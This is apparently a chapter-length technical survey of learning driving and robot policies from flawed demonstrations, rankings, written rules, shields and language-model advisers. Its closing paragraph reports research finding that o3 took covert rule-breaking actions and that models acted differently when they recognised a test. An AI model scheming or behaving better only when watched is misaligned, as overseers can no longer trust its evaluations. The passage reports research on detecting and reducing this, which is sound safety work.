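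A learner can also combine the skills of specialists. Abreu and colleagues prove that, with two experts, this works only if the expert who does better in a situation tends to supply more of the recordings of it. In dangerous driving, the opposite may be true, because careless drivers may supply most of the recordings of late braking.

Joining parts of different attempts is often called stitching. In the earlier example, a driver brakes well but releases the pedal too soon, at 3 m/s. Another driver clips a parked van on the way, but brakes fully when the car is 2.75 m from the obstacle and moving at 3 m/s, and stops 2 m short. The first car also rolled through that distance at that speed, so a learner could follow the first driver up to that point and the second from there on. This only works if the good parts of each attempt can be identified and the two situations match in every way that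 matters, including the road surface. *Robust Offline Imitation Learning Through State-level Trajectory Stitching* (2025) searches for places to join attempts using a simplified model of how situations follow one another.

Inferring the demonstrators' goal could bring the largest improvement, because the learner can then find actions that no demonstrator tried. But the learner can't tell from a recording of a collision that the driver wanted to stop, so somebody has to indicate which attempts were better. The learner usually has to practise as well.

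### Weighting the recorded actions

The simplest way to use a judgment of quality is to add weights to behavior cloning. Training then minimizes

Σ wⱼ ℓ(aⱼ, f(sⱼ, θ)) / Σ wⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight of recorded pair j. Selecting demonstrations before training is the special case in which every weight is 0 or 1. As *Good in Bad (GiB)* (2026) notes, an engineer can assign a weight to each action, to a segment or to a whole trajectory. *Grana* (2026) gives each action in a long robot task a weight of 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on how much progress the task makes at that moment. This requires a sensible measure of progress. If the braking car's progress were its distance along the road, a full stop would get a low weight.

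Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, take the weights from *confidence scores*. A score r(s, a) is the probability that a recorded pair came from an optimal demonstrator rather than a flawed one. If α is the share of optimal pairs in the data, Bayes' rule gives

p(s, a | optimal) = r(s, a) · p(s, a) / α

so giving each pair the weight r/α makes the whole dataset resemble the optimal part of it. In the example at 13 m, suppose a labeller gives the 60% of drivers who brake fully a score of 0.9, and those who release the pedal 0.1. Weighted cloning with a squared penalty then brakes at 5.59 m/s² and stops the car 11 cm short. If the labeller is less certain and gives scores of 0.8 and 0.2, the policy brakes at 5.14 m/s² and hits the obstacle at about 3 m/s. Both labellers know which action is better, but the policy stays safe only with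 the more confident one.

Scores may be easier to collect than demonstrations because a labeller doesn't need the demonstrator's physical skill. Wu and colleagues suggest that basketball fans could score professionals' play. They also need scores for only some of the data, because a classifier trained on the scored pairs, with help from the unscored ones, estimates the rest. They used the weights in adversarial imitation, in which one network learns to distinguish the policy's behavior from the demonstrators', and the policy is trained by trial and error until the network can't tell them apart. Weighted cloning doesn't require trial and error. Experiments with confidence scores don't always involve people. *Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations* (2023) used the demonstrator's normalized reward as the score when it tested Wu and colleagues' methods.

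Without scores, an engineer can start from a few trusted expert demonstrations. In a method called DWBC, a classifier learns to recognize expert behavior in a larger mixed collection, allowing for the possibility that some of the unlabelled recordings are also good. Its output sets the weights. *Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* (2024) points out that because such a classifier measures resemblance to the expert, it gives small weights to good demonstrations that are unlike the expert's, and so wastes them. The paper proposes weighting by *advantage*, which is how much better an action turns out than what the demonstrator would usually achieve from the same situation. A safe swerve where the expert braked would then keep a high weight.

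Methods without trusted examples have to assume something about what most demonstrations are like. In *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), at least half of the demonstrations were suboptimal, and a classifier designed for mostly good data became unreliable. *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023) describes how estimated confidence can likewise drift until it favors the flawed behavior because that behavior is more common.

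Chen, Yong and Sun (2025), in *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models*, repair suspect data instead of giving it a low weight. They treat the most typical half of the recorded situations and actions as clean, then train a network on that half to correct the rest. They assume that errors in the recorded situations are independent of errors in the actions, as sensor glitches might be. A driver's late reaction breaks that assumption, because the error depends on the situation. They also warn that infrequent actions, such as closing a gripper, can be essential to a task, and they compare each sample with its nearest neighbours to avoid discarding them. That wouldn't protect an emergency stop that appears only once in the data, and the method could change its hard braking to resemble ordinary driving.

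One trajectory can also contain both good and bad moments. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) uses demonstrators' retries to find the short stretches where something went wrong, and gives them less weight. But even perfect weights only change how much the policy copies each recorded action, so if every driver braked late, the policy will brake late too.

### Learning a reward from rankings

To do better than the best recorded action, a learner needs a way to score actions nobody recorded. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo et al., 2019) introduced an influential method for this called T-REX. Someone ranks the demonstrations from worst to best. A network then learns to assign a reward to each situation so that better demonstrations have higher total reward, and reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximize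 that reward.

The network learns from pairs. If it predicts returns R₁ for the worse trajectory and R₂ for the better one, the model gives the probability that a judge prefers the better one as

P = exp(R₂) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

For predicted returns of 2 and 3, this probability, P, is 20.1/(7.4 + 20.1), or 0.73. The training penalty is −ln P, here 0.31. If the network had predicted the returns the wrong way round, P would be 0.27 and the penalty 1.31, so training would raise the higher-ranked trajectory's predicted return relative to the other's. P depends only on the difference between the returns, so returns of 102 and 103 give the same probability as 2 and 3. The ranking therefore doesn't determine how good either trajectory is in absolute terms.

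Twelve demonstrations form only 66 pairs, so T-REX compares short clips cut from them. For most of the Atari games they tested, Brown and colleagues took 6,000 pairs of clips from 12 demonstrations by partly trained programs. A clip from the better demonstration may show worse play than the clip it is compared with, but such errors mostly average out over thousands of pairs.

The resulting policies beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games. In Breakout, the best demonstration scored 32 and the T-REX policy averaged 221. In Hero, the best demonstration scored 13,235 and the policy scored zero. These results come from the best of three training runs. Each run required 50 million frames of play, and for surgery or emergency driving, only a simulator could provide that much practice.

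Those rankings came from the true game scores. When Brown and colleagues asked crowd workers to compare videos instead, the workers' combined judgments were right for 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games. In a separate hopping task, where the researchers introduced errors by randomly swapping neighbouring trajectories, T-REX tolerated up to about 15% of pairs in the wrong order. Raters who all prefer gentle braking would make systematic errors rather than random ones, and more comparisons from them would only strengthen the network's bias toward gentle braking.

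### Adding a few human preferences

Ranking a whole collection takes effort, and confidence scores are hard for people to give precisely and consistently. Cao, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Limited Preference Aided Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations*, therefore ask for a small number of comparisons. Their method, PAIL, works as follows:

1. A judge compares pairs of clips from the demonstrations, and a network learns a reward from the answers using the same formula as T-REX.
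2. Each demonstration gets a weight proportional to exp(R/β), where R is its predicted return. With returns of 2 and 3 and β = 1, the weights are 0.27 and 0.73. With β = 5, they are 0.45 and 0.55.
3. The policy learns to imitate the weighted demonstrations through adversarial training, which requires practice.
4. The method adds the policy's best recent attempts to the demonstrations, asks for more comparisons and repeats.

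Weighting lets the policy approach the best demonstrations, and the fourth step lets it surpass them. With ten demonstrations and 60 comparisons, PAIL beat the best demonstration in 16 of 18 tests on simulated walking and running tasks. Its average score was 73.2% higher than that of earlier methods. In one walking task, 20 comparisons worked about as well as 60. But a program, rather than a person, made every comparison by consulting the true reward, so these results indicate how few comparisons PAIL needs when every answer is correct.

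A small navigation task, in which the agent had to reach a target without leaving a circle, is more informative about danger. In the demonstrations, the agent reached the target 58% of the time and never left the circle. The PAIL policy reached the target 87% of the time but left the circle in 1.7% of cases. Two methods that used the preference reward directly for reinforcement learning produced policies that left it in 75% and 41% of cases. If the circle were the edge of an artery, an engineer would want to enforce it as a constraint rather than rely on the reward to keep the agent inside.

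Gong, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Regularized Policy Optimization with Imperfect Demonstrations*, explain why replacing the demonstrations can help. Many methods, World Engine among them, start from a policy learned by imitation and penalize it for moving away during practice. Gong and colleagues prove that if the reward depends only on the situation, the average reward per decision can differ from the demonstrator's by at most

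max |r| · √(2 · H · KL)

where H is the horizon and KL measures the average difference between the two policies' choices. With 20 decisions, rewards between −1 and 1, and a KL of 0.001, the limit is 0.2. The penalty keeps the policy stable but also ties it to a bad teacher. Their method trains a policy, uses its best attempts to replace worse demonstrations, and starts again from the improved set. In a simulated task of controlling an aircraft's attitude, performance rose in each of four rounds. This method needs no human comparisons, but it does need a reward and a way to score attempts.

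### Advantage conditioning on real robots

Weighting nearly discards bad actions, although a policy could learn from them what to avoid. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes an alternative in which the policy takes the desired outcome as an input. During training, the policy learns which actions went with good outcomes and which went with bad ones. In use, the input is always a good outcome.

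Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, applied this idea to a large robot policy at the company Physical Intelligence. The policy takes camera pictures and a written instruction and outputs movements. Its training method, RECAP, combines demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and corrections by people who take over during those attempts:

1. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
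2. A *value model* learns to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for attempts that fail.
3. The value model estimates the advantage of each recorded action. If it predicts 100 remaining steps and, ten steps later, predicts 80, the robot has gained ten steps more than expected, so the advantage is +10. If it predicts 95, the advantage is −5.
4. Actions with an advantage above a threshold get the label "Advantage: positive", and the others get "Advantage: negative". Human corrections always get the positive label.
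5. The policy trains on all the data, with the label as an extra input, and receives the positive label when it runs.

In the example at 13 m, drivers who brake would get the positive label and drivers who release the pedal would get the negative label. A policy that learned the difference would brake at 6 m/s² when asked for positively labeled behavior, whereas confidence weighting only moved the average toward that value.

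The researchers tested the policy on folding laundry, making espresso with a commercial machine and assembling cardboard boxes. Practice on the robot more than doubled successes per hour for espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failures. The success rate exceeded 90% in every task except the varied laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours.

Another test concerned a single recurring mistake, folding a shirt with its collar face down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no corrections or new demonstrations, the policy folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues also compared ways of using the same data to train a policy to fold T-shirts and shorts. Weighted cloning, with weights based on advantage, reached a reasonable success rate but produced a much slower policy than conditioning did. This result favours conditioning over weighting, but it comes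 from only one task.

These comparisons are all between policies, so they show that the robot improved with practice, but not that it outperformed the people who demonstrated the tasks. The labels also depend on human judgment. A person decides what counts as success, and the method treats every correction as good, although Amin and colleagues acknowledge that even experts don't correct consistently. If a supervisor brakes too late, the policy learns from the late braking as if it were correct.

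In one extension of the method, *GigaBrain-0.5M* (2026), a network predicts both the value and the future situations, and the policy receives both predictions. But the robot still has to fail in order to improve, which is harmless when it is making coffee or folding shirts but not when the task is dangerous.

### Criticism in words

Scores, rankings and advantage labels can mark an action as bad without indicating how to fix it. *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) labels each recorded action with a short text describing the progress of the task, the quality of the action and the correction needed. A label for the braking car might read "approaching the obstacle, braking too weakly, press harder".

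The method starts with a few expert demonstrations and a larger mixed collection. A program writes a label for every recorded action. A small language model, the captioner, then learns to predict the label from the situation and the action, and the researchers freeze it. Finally, the policy trains on the expert demonstrations with the penalty

(copying error) + λ · max(0, log p(label | expert's action) − log p(label | policy's action))

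where p is the probability that the captioner gives to the expert's label, and λ sets the strength of the second term. The logarithms are averages over the pieces of text in the label. Treating the label as one piece, suppose it has a probability of 0.8 given the expert's braking but 0.2 given the policy's. The second term is then λ · ln 4, or about 1.4λ. Once the policy's action fits the label as well as the expert's does, the term is zero. The policy never copies the flawed demonstrations. They affect it only through the captioner, which learns from them what bad actions look like.

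The table gives success rates in percent on eight simulated tasks, averaged over five training runs. A *diffusion policy* generates an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, and can represent several good actions without averaging them. Both plain versions learned only from the expert demonstrations.

| Task | Cloning | Classifier-weighted cloning (DWBC) | Cloning with critique | Diffusion | Diffusion with critique |
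| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross a maze | 79.6 | 85.2 | 81.6 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| Park a car | 96.4 | 98.0 | 96.8 | 96.0 | 97.6 |
| Sweep a block | 76.0 | 66.0 | 90.0 | 94.0 | 96.8 |
| Close a box | 54.8 | 64.8 | 80.4 | 64.8 | 69.2 |
| Push two blocks | 34.4 | 26.0 | 47.2 | 83.6 | 88.0 |
| Insert a peg | 66.4 | 60.8 | 67.2 | 53.6 | 56.8 |
| Hammer a nail | 96.0 | 88.0 | 99.2 | 79.2 | 80.0 |
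| Move a ball | 70.8 | 48.0 | 71.2 | 67.2 | 77.6 |
| Average | 71.8 | 67.1 | 79.2 | 79.1 | 82.6 |

Nearly all of the improvement from adding critique to plain cloning came from sweeping, closing the box and pushing blocks. Switching to a diffusion policy without any critique raised the average by the same amount. Classifier weighting did worse than ignoring the flawed demonstrations on five of the eight tasks, which is a reason to test it against plain cloning before relying on it. Yang and colleagues also tried two other cloning-based methods for mixed demonstrations. On six tasks, at least one of these two methods or classifier weighting equalled or beat cloning with critique, but none of the three matched its average.

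The labels could help because of their language or because of the extra information they carry. The program computes them from features that engineers designed for each task, such as the distance to an object and whether the gripper is closed. Those features contain knowledge about the task that plain cloning never receives. To separate the two explanations, Yang and colleagues gave the policy the same labels in simpler forms. Cloning averaged 73.3% when they reduced each label to a single reward and 74.2% when they reduced it to categories, compared with 79.2% for the full text. The wording therefore seems to help on average, though the simpler versions did better on some tasks. When they shuffled the labels so that they no longer matched the actions, success at closing the box fell to 55.6%, about the same as with no labels.

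Replacing the hand-designed features is difficult. When Yang and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini write the labels for closing the box, success with cloning fell to 55.2%. o4-mini's advice on correcting the movement matched the program's only 18.8% of the time. A larger captioner raised success to 61.6%, and with a diffusion policy success reached 71.2%, slightly better than with the program's labels. Stronger models now exist and may describe movements better.

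An engineer could easily write such a program for the braking car, because speed and distance determine whether the braking is sufficient. But a surgeon may judge a cut by how the tissue stretches and changes colour. The labels will not reflect these cues unless a sensor measures them and somebody has turned them into features.

### Where the methods stop working

The people who provide scores, rankings or comparisons may share the demonstrators' blind spots. Their reliability also depends on the question. Someone who has never driven on ice can judge a stop on a dry road but may misjudge one on ice. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, simulated four teachers with different specialities. In a walking task, a policy trained on answers from randomly chosen teachers scored 259, while one trained on answers from the most expert teacher for each question scored 890. The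 researchers knew each teacher's speciality because they had programmed it. With real surgeons, someone would have to find out who is expert in what, and for some questions no available teacher may be reliable.

Learned rewards can also be wrong in situations the data doesn't cover. Suppose an engineer ranks three recordings of the braking car. The best stops 8 m short of the obstacle, the next stops 2 m short and the worst hits it. A reward that grows with the remaining gap fits this ranking, but reinforcement learning would use it to produce a car that stops as soon as it detects anything ahead. An engineer who anticipated this could rule out the reward by adding a recording of a needlessly early stop, ranked below the 8 m one. Brown and colleagues observed a similar problem in Pong, where the learned reward favoured long games without a decisive result.

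Cao and colleagues measured this problem when they tested PAIL on a simulated running task. The correlation between the learned reward and the true one was 0.86 on PAIL's demonstrations, including those it had added, but 0.12 and 0.60 on attempts collected by two other learning methods. This is why they use the reward to weight demonstrations instead of letting a policy maximize it directly.

Weighting or ranking recordings cannot add a danger that none of them contains. If there are no recordings of a ladder emergency, counting such emergencies a thousand times as heavily as ordinary stops has no effect. A robot's own attempts help only if it meets the danger. If the emergency occurs in one of every 1,000 approaches, 1,200 attempts of the kind that fixed the shirt collar would include about one, and it might injure someone. *RePO-VLA* (2026) notes that ordinary robot runs contain relatively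 few severe failures, so its researchers deliberately made objects slip or move and then collected corrections. This can work with objects on a table or a car in a simulator.

A policy may still handle a danger missing from the recordings by generalizing. Abreu and colleagues argue that a model can combine several experts' knowledge to answer a question none of them could, if it represents that knowledge in a common form. For example, a network that represents both a ladder and a stopped car as an obstacle at a certain distance might brake for a ladder even if no recording contains one. If it has instead learned to respond to red brake lights, it won't brake for the ladder, and weighting the same recordings better can't correct that.

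### Weak supervisors of strong language models

Researchers have studied learning from inferior teachers most directly in language models. In *weak-to-strong* experiments, they train a capable model only on a weaker model's answers and test whether it outperforms the weaker model. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts the original 2023 result, in which a GPT-4-level model learned from a GPT-2-level one and recovered a substantial fraction of the difference in performance between them. Common explanations are that the student can represent more than the teacher, or that training stops before the student has learned the teacher's errors.

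In theory, the student can improve greatly on the teacher. Oliveira and Paquette (2026) found in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* that in a simple kind of two-layer network, the student's error can shrink as the square of the teacher's. Apart from a constant factor, cutting the teacher's error tenfold then cuts the student's a hundredfold. They also identified conditions under which the student doesn't improve on the teacher.

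*Trust Functions* (2026) emphasizes that students trained on weak labels still do worse than those trained on correct ones, and that confidently wrong labels do the most damage when the situations change. It treats the problem as one of learning when to trust the weak teacher, much as confidence weighting does for demonstrations. The results are encouraging for robot policies that start from broad training, as π∗0.6 does. They are less encouraging for a small network trained only on a few hundred flawed operations, because it has little other knowledge to correct its teachers' errors.

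### Choosing a method

The table is for engineers who have already tried plain cloning on the best available demonstrations. "Practice" means letting an unfinished policy act and fail.

| Available data and labels | Method to try | Practice needed | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Many demonstrators in the same situations, no labels | Cloning that picks the most common action | None | Most demonstrators share a mistake |
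| A few trusted demonstrations and a large mixed collection | Classifier-weighted cloning | None | Good actions unlike the expert's get low weights |
| Confidence scores for some actions | Confidence-weighted cloning | None | Cautious scores leave too much weight on bad actions |
| A few trusted demonstrations, a mixed collection, and measurable signs of good technique | Language critique | None | The features omit something an expert would notice |
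| Ranked attempts and an accurate simulator | T-REX | Millions of simulated steps | The policy exploits errors in the learned reward |
| About ten demonstrations, tens of reliable comparisons and an accurate simulator | PAIL | Extensive, in simulation | The policy crosses limits that the demonstrators respected |
| Demonstrations, success labels and a robot that can fail harmlessly | Advantage conditioning, with corrections if possible | Hundreds of real attempts | The value model or a correction labels a bad action as good |
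| No recording of the danger | None of these until someone simulates it, safely induces it or writes a rule for it | Depends on the source | Good average results hide the gap |

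## Using written rules and instructions where examples are missing

Writing a rule is easier than showing examples when the right action depends on a few measurable quantities and the danger is too rare or too serious to demonstrate. For example, a person can write "brake fully when the stopping distance nears the gap to the obstacle" without ever having seen a ladder fall off a truck. Rules are harder to write for skills that people have but can't describe, such as judging how hard to pull on tissue before cutting it.

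An engineer can use a written rule such as "brake near an obstacle" as advice, as a reward or as a hard block. Advice makes braking more likely at first, but training can override it. A reward gives the policy points for braking near an obstacle, but the policy must learn to earn them by trial and error. A block removes coasting from the available actions. It protects the car from the first attempt onward, but if the rule is wrong, training can't override it.

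### Turning vague advice into numbers

Most driving advice is vague, like "if you're close and going fast, brake". *KoGuN* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2020) builds such sentences into a policy using *fuzzy logic*, in which a statement can be true to any degree from 0 to 1.

Suppose an engineer decides that "distance short" is fully true at 10 m and fades to false at 30 m, while "speed high" starts to be true at 6 m/s and is fully true at 16 m/s. When the car is 14 m from the obstacle and moving at 12 m/s, "distance short" is true to degree 0.8 and "speed high" to degree 0.6. A rule that joins conditions with "and" is only as strong as its weakest condition, so "if distance is short and speed is high, brake" has strength min(0.8, 0.6) = 0.6. Another rule, "if distance is long, coast", has strength 0.2 if "long" is the opposite of "short". When several rules recommend the same action, the action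 takes the strength of the strongest one.

These strengths are the starting preferences, 0.6 for braking and 0.2 for coasting. KoGuN then improves on them:

1. Each condition gets a trainable weight, and so does the whole rule. The strength of the braking rule becomes β₃ · min(β₁ · 0.8, β₂ · 0.6), with every weight starting at 1.
2. A second network takes the preferences and outputs refined ones. A further network sets its parameters according to the situation, so the same preferences can lead to different corrections in different places.
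3. The policy mixes the rules' preferences p with the refined ones p′, as w · p + (1 − w) · p′. It then turns the result into probabilities that strongly favour the higher number. The share w falls from 0.7 to 0.1 during training.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights and the networks together, except that the refining network's errors don't affect the rule weights. Early in training, that network knows nothing and could spoil them.

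The weights matter because the rule is crude. At 12 m/s, its strength is 0.6 both at 18 m, where the car can stop with 6 m to spare, and at 10 m, where it is too late to stop. If training lowers β₁ to 0.6, the strength rises from 0.36 at 18 m to 0.6 at 10 m.

Suppose the refining network outputs 0.5 for both actions at the start of training. The mixed preferences are then 0.57 for braking and 0.29 for coasting, and with the settings in the *KoGuN* experiments, the car brakes 94% of the time. If the network outputs 0.9 for coasting and 0.1 for braking by the end of training, the car brakes only about once in 900 decisions, although the rule still recommends braking. This change helps if the rule was wrong, but if the rule was right and the reward was badly designed, training has overridden good advice.

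Zhang and colleagues tested KoGuN on four simple simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft with two kinds of control, and playing the game Flappy Bird. The pole task used six rules. The rules performed poorly alone, but policies that started from them learned much faster than ordinary reinforcement learning. KoGuN's advantage grew when the reward for balancing the pole arrived only every 50, 100 or 250 steps. With longer delays, ordinary reinforcement learning hardly learned, while KoGuN still learned effective policies. On the pole task, trainable rules worked better than fixed ones, and the rules used alone performed better as training progressed.

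The rules in these experiments were rough and incomplete but broadly correct, and the experiments did not include a backwards rule. If someone swapped "brake" and "coast" in the example, the car would coast 94% of the time at the start of training. In a simulator, the policy could unlearn this after some crashes. An advantage of rules is that people can read them, and Qing and colleagues list logic rules among the designs that make a policy understandable by construction. However, a rule's trained weight can be harder to interpret than its wording.

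### Reward from an instruction

*Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Goyal, Niekum and Mooney, 2019) uses instructions as a source of reward in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which random exploration rarely reaches a goal. Crowd workers described three-second clips of people playing. The researchers trained a network called LEARN on 6,870 of these descriptions to judge whether a sentence fits a series of actions.

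For a new task, a person writes an instruction such as "Jump over the skull while going to the left". At each step, LEARN estimates the probability p that the actions so far fit the instruction. The score is φ = p − (1 − p), and the policy's extra reward is

γ · φ(now) − φ(one step earlier)

where γ, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. If p rises from 0.6 to 0.7, φ rises from 0.2 to 0.4 and the policy earns about 0.2. If p falls back, it loses about the same amount.

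Since gains and losses cancel, the policy can't collect points by going back and forth. Goyal and colleagues prove that a policy that was best without the instruction is still best with it. A bad instruction can therefore slow learning but can't change the goal. For the same reason, this method can't enforce a rule like "never cross the line", because the best policy will still cross it if that is the quickest way to the goal.

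After 500,000 steps of training on each of 15 tasks, policies with instructions had completed the task 1,529 times on average, compared with 903 for those without. Learning was significantly faster in 11 tasks and significantly slower in one. In that task, LEARN handled the word "jump" poorly, probably because players use it for three different actions: jumping straight up, to the left and to the right. LEARN also uses only how often each action occurred, so it can't distinguish "brake, then steer" from "steer, then brake", or use the word "skull". *Temporal Video-Language Alignment Network for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Ramachandra and Yu, 2023) describes an extended version that completed the tasks more often on average.

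### Blocking actions with a shield

If breaking a rule could kill someone, an engineer will want a stronger safeguard than a change in the reward. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, put a checker called a *shield* between the policy and the machine. The shield can either give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from or replace the policy's choice if it is unsafe. Replacement works even with a policy that has finished training. But a policy trained with replacement may keep choosing unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

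To build a shield, an engineer writes the rule in *temporal logic*, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "at the next step". Software then does the rest:

1. It converts the rule into a small machine that tracks whether the rule still holds.
2. It combines this with a coarse model of everything the environment might do.
3. It treats the combination as a game in which the environment always makes the worst possible move, and finds every situation from which the shield can keep the rule forever.
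4. It allows only actions that are certain to lead to another of those situations.

The braking car can slow by 6 m/s², so at speed v it is safe if the gap is at least v²/12. At 12 m/s it needs 12 m to stop, and coasting for one decision uses another 1.2 m, so the shield allows coasting only when the gap is at least 13.2 m. A checker that considered only the next step would allow coasting until the car was almost touching the obstacle. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank whose valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. The level could rise by two litres a second, so the shield doesn't let the valve open when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

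In one experiment, a simulated car had to learn to drive around a block without hitting the walls. It never crashed when it had a shield, and it learned faster than it did without one, when it was still crashing at the end of training.

### The model behind the guarantee

A shield's guarantee holds only if its model includes everything the real environment might do that affects the rule. The model can be coarse but not optimistic. If it assumes dry-road braking, the shield won't prevent the simulator-trained car from crashing on a damp road. The proof doesn't cover this crash because the game that produces the shield counts any event the model rules out as a win for the shield.

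An assumption of weaker brakes would prevent the crash, but the car would then brake too early on dry roads, as it does after training with randomized friction. The guarantee also requires that the sensors measure distance and speed correctly and that the car starts in a situation where it can still stop.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that most shields require advance knowledge of how the environment behaves. Their method estimates this from samples and accounts for the uncertainty. Suppose the car stops in time in all 50 test stops on a damp road. The best estimate of the failure rate is zero, but the 95% confidence interval extends to 7.1%. If the rule permits a failure rate of up to 5%, a shield based on the best estimate allows the manoeuvre, while a shield based on the interval blocks it. After 72 stops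 without a failure, the interval-based shield would allow it too.

In tests on small simulated problems, including a version of Pacman, shields based on single estimates often missed the required level of safety when there was little data. The interval-based shields met it, but earned less reward until they had more samples. With very few samples, the intervals were sometimes too wide for any shield to meet the requirement. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues drew between 10 and 20,000 samples from a simulator for every combination of situation and action. Collecting that many on a road would be dangerous.

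Samples also can't prove that an event never happens. To rule out events that don't appear in the data, the method has to assume that every possible event has at least some minimum probability. If the engineer sets that minimum at one in 1,000, the guarantee doesn't cover a ladder that falls once in 10,000 approaches. (Engineers can also try to learn the safety limit itself from data, which raises other problems.)

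### Language models as driving advisers

Someone has to write each rule, but language models have already been trained on a great deal of driving advice. In *Large Language Model guided Deep Reinforcement Learning for Decision Making*, Pang, Wang and Li (2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4o in place of a human expert during training. The task was to drive a simulated car across four lanes of traffic to a point 500 m ahead within 20 seconds.

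Before each action, the method calculates the *time to collision*, which is the gap to another vehicle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. It checks the vehicles ahead and behind in the new lane if the policy chooses a lane change, and in the current lane otherwise. If either time is below a threshold, GPT-4o's action replaces the policy's. Training also pushes the policy toward choices similar to GPT-4o's.

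In 50 test drives without GPT-4o, the trained policy reached the target 90% of the time and crashed the other 10%. A policy trained by reinforcement learning alone reached it 8% of the time and crashed 26% of the time. GPT-4o took an average of 3.72 seconds to make a decision, during which the braking car would travel 45 m. The trained policy took 0.01 seconds, so it makes sense to use the language model to train the policy but not to drive the car.

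The 90% result came from letting GPT-4o intervene only in randomly chosen training episodes. When it could intervene in all of them, the policy did better during training but much worse on its own, succeeding 44% of the time and crashing 56% of the time. Pang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of exploration. If GPT-4o always intervenes, the policy has little chance to learn the consequences of its own mistakes.

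### Who checks the adviser?

This design applies the time-to-collision test to the policy's action but not to GPT-4o's replacement, which could be worse. The test also can't distinguish between braking, coasting and accelerating, because it uses only the current gaps and speeds. The braking car starts 1.67 seconds from a collision. With a threshold of 2 seconds, the method would treat the policy's decision to brake as hazardous and do whatever GPT-4o recommended.

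Language models can also fail to follow written instructions. Anvar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs The Way Forward?*, tested two small language models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B, as drivers on simulated highways. Their instructions were to prefer a clearly safer lane when the current one had less than 2 seconds to collision. In one test case, the time to collision was 1 second in the current and left lanes and 4 seconds in the right lane. Both models chose to slow down and stay in their lane.

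The instructions also included a target speed of about 30 m/s when it was safe. On one highway, Gemma avoided a collision in 94% of runs, but its average speed was about 20.5 m/s and it never changed lanes. A slow car in this simulator has few cars to hit because the other traffic drives away from it.

Anvar and colleagues also had the models score each action from 0 to 10 while an ordinary policy learned by reinforcement learning. Unlike LEARN's rewards, these scores don't cancel out, so they can change which policy is best. On the standard highway, after the longer training period, the policy trained without a language model avoided collisions in 89% of runs and averaged 26.8 m/s. When Gemma's scores made up half of the reward, the policy avoided collisions in 99% of runs but averaged only 22.6 m/s. With Qwen's scores, it avoided collisions in only 57% of runs and averaged 27.8 m/s. Both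 models had the same prompt, so the choice of model determined whether the car drove more slowly with fewer collisions or faster with more. Larger models may score actions better, but an engineer would still have to test the particular model.

A better approach is to have ordinary code work out the consequences. *Jev with Foresight* (Qu, Chen and Labi, 2026) does this for Jev, a fast model that reads text and chooses among fixed options. For each available action, a small network predicts how nearby vehicles will move over the next two seconds. Code then calculates whether the car would collide and how close it would come, and Jev receives the result in words.

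When Jev had only a description of the scene, it crashed in 26.0% of attempts to merge on a simulated highway. With the predicted consequences, it crashed in 2.4%. A much simpler prediction, which assumed that the other human-driven vehicles would keep their speed and direction, lowered the rate to 2.8%, so most of the benefit came from giving Jev any prediction of the consequences. In simulations based on recordings of real traffic, the crash rate fell from 48.2% to 2.8%. Each decision took about a quarter of a second. Qu and colleagues did not test the system on a vehicle, and it received exact positions instead of camera images.

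Jev's instructions forbade actions labelled dangerous if a safe one was available, but nothing enforced this rule. Jev complied in 98.7% of the decisions where it could. A hard block would have changed the choice in only one of the 12 merging crashes. In eight others, a car was trapped near the end of the ramp, and every option had looked dangerous for several decisions. Preventing those crashes would require looking more than two seconds ahead, as a shield does when it computes which situations have no safe way out.

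### Training language models from written principles

Developers of language models have a similar shortage of examples, because collecting harmful answers exposes people to unpleasant or dangerous material and expert answers are expensive. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) therefore used a short list of written principles. A model answered a harmful request, criticized its answer according to one of the principles and rewrote it. After training on the rewritten answers, the model used the principles to choose between pairs of answers, and these choices were used to train a reward model for reinforcement learning. People still judged which answers were helpful, but they didn't have to label harmful ones.

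OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (2024) taught models the text of a safety policy. A model wrote reasoning and answers with the policy in its prompt, and a second model graded them against the policy. The best ones became training examples, with the policy removed from the prompt so that the model being trained had to learn to recall the relevant rules. The models were then trained with reinforcement learning, again with a model as the grader.

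In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, used deliberative alignment to teach models principles against covert rule-breaking. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* reports that the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often recognized that they were being tested, which itself made covert actions less likely, so some of the improvement may disappear in ordinary use.

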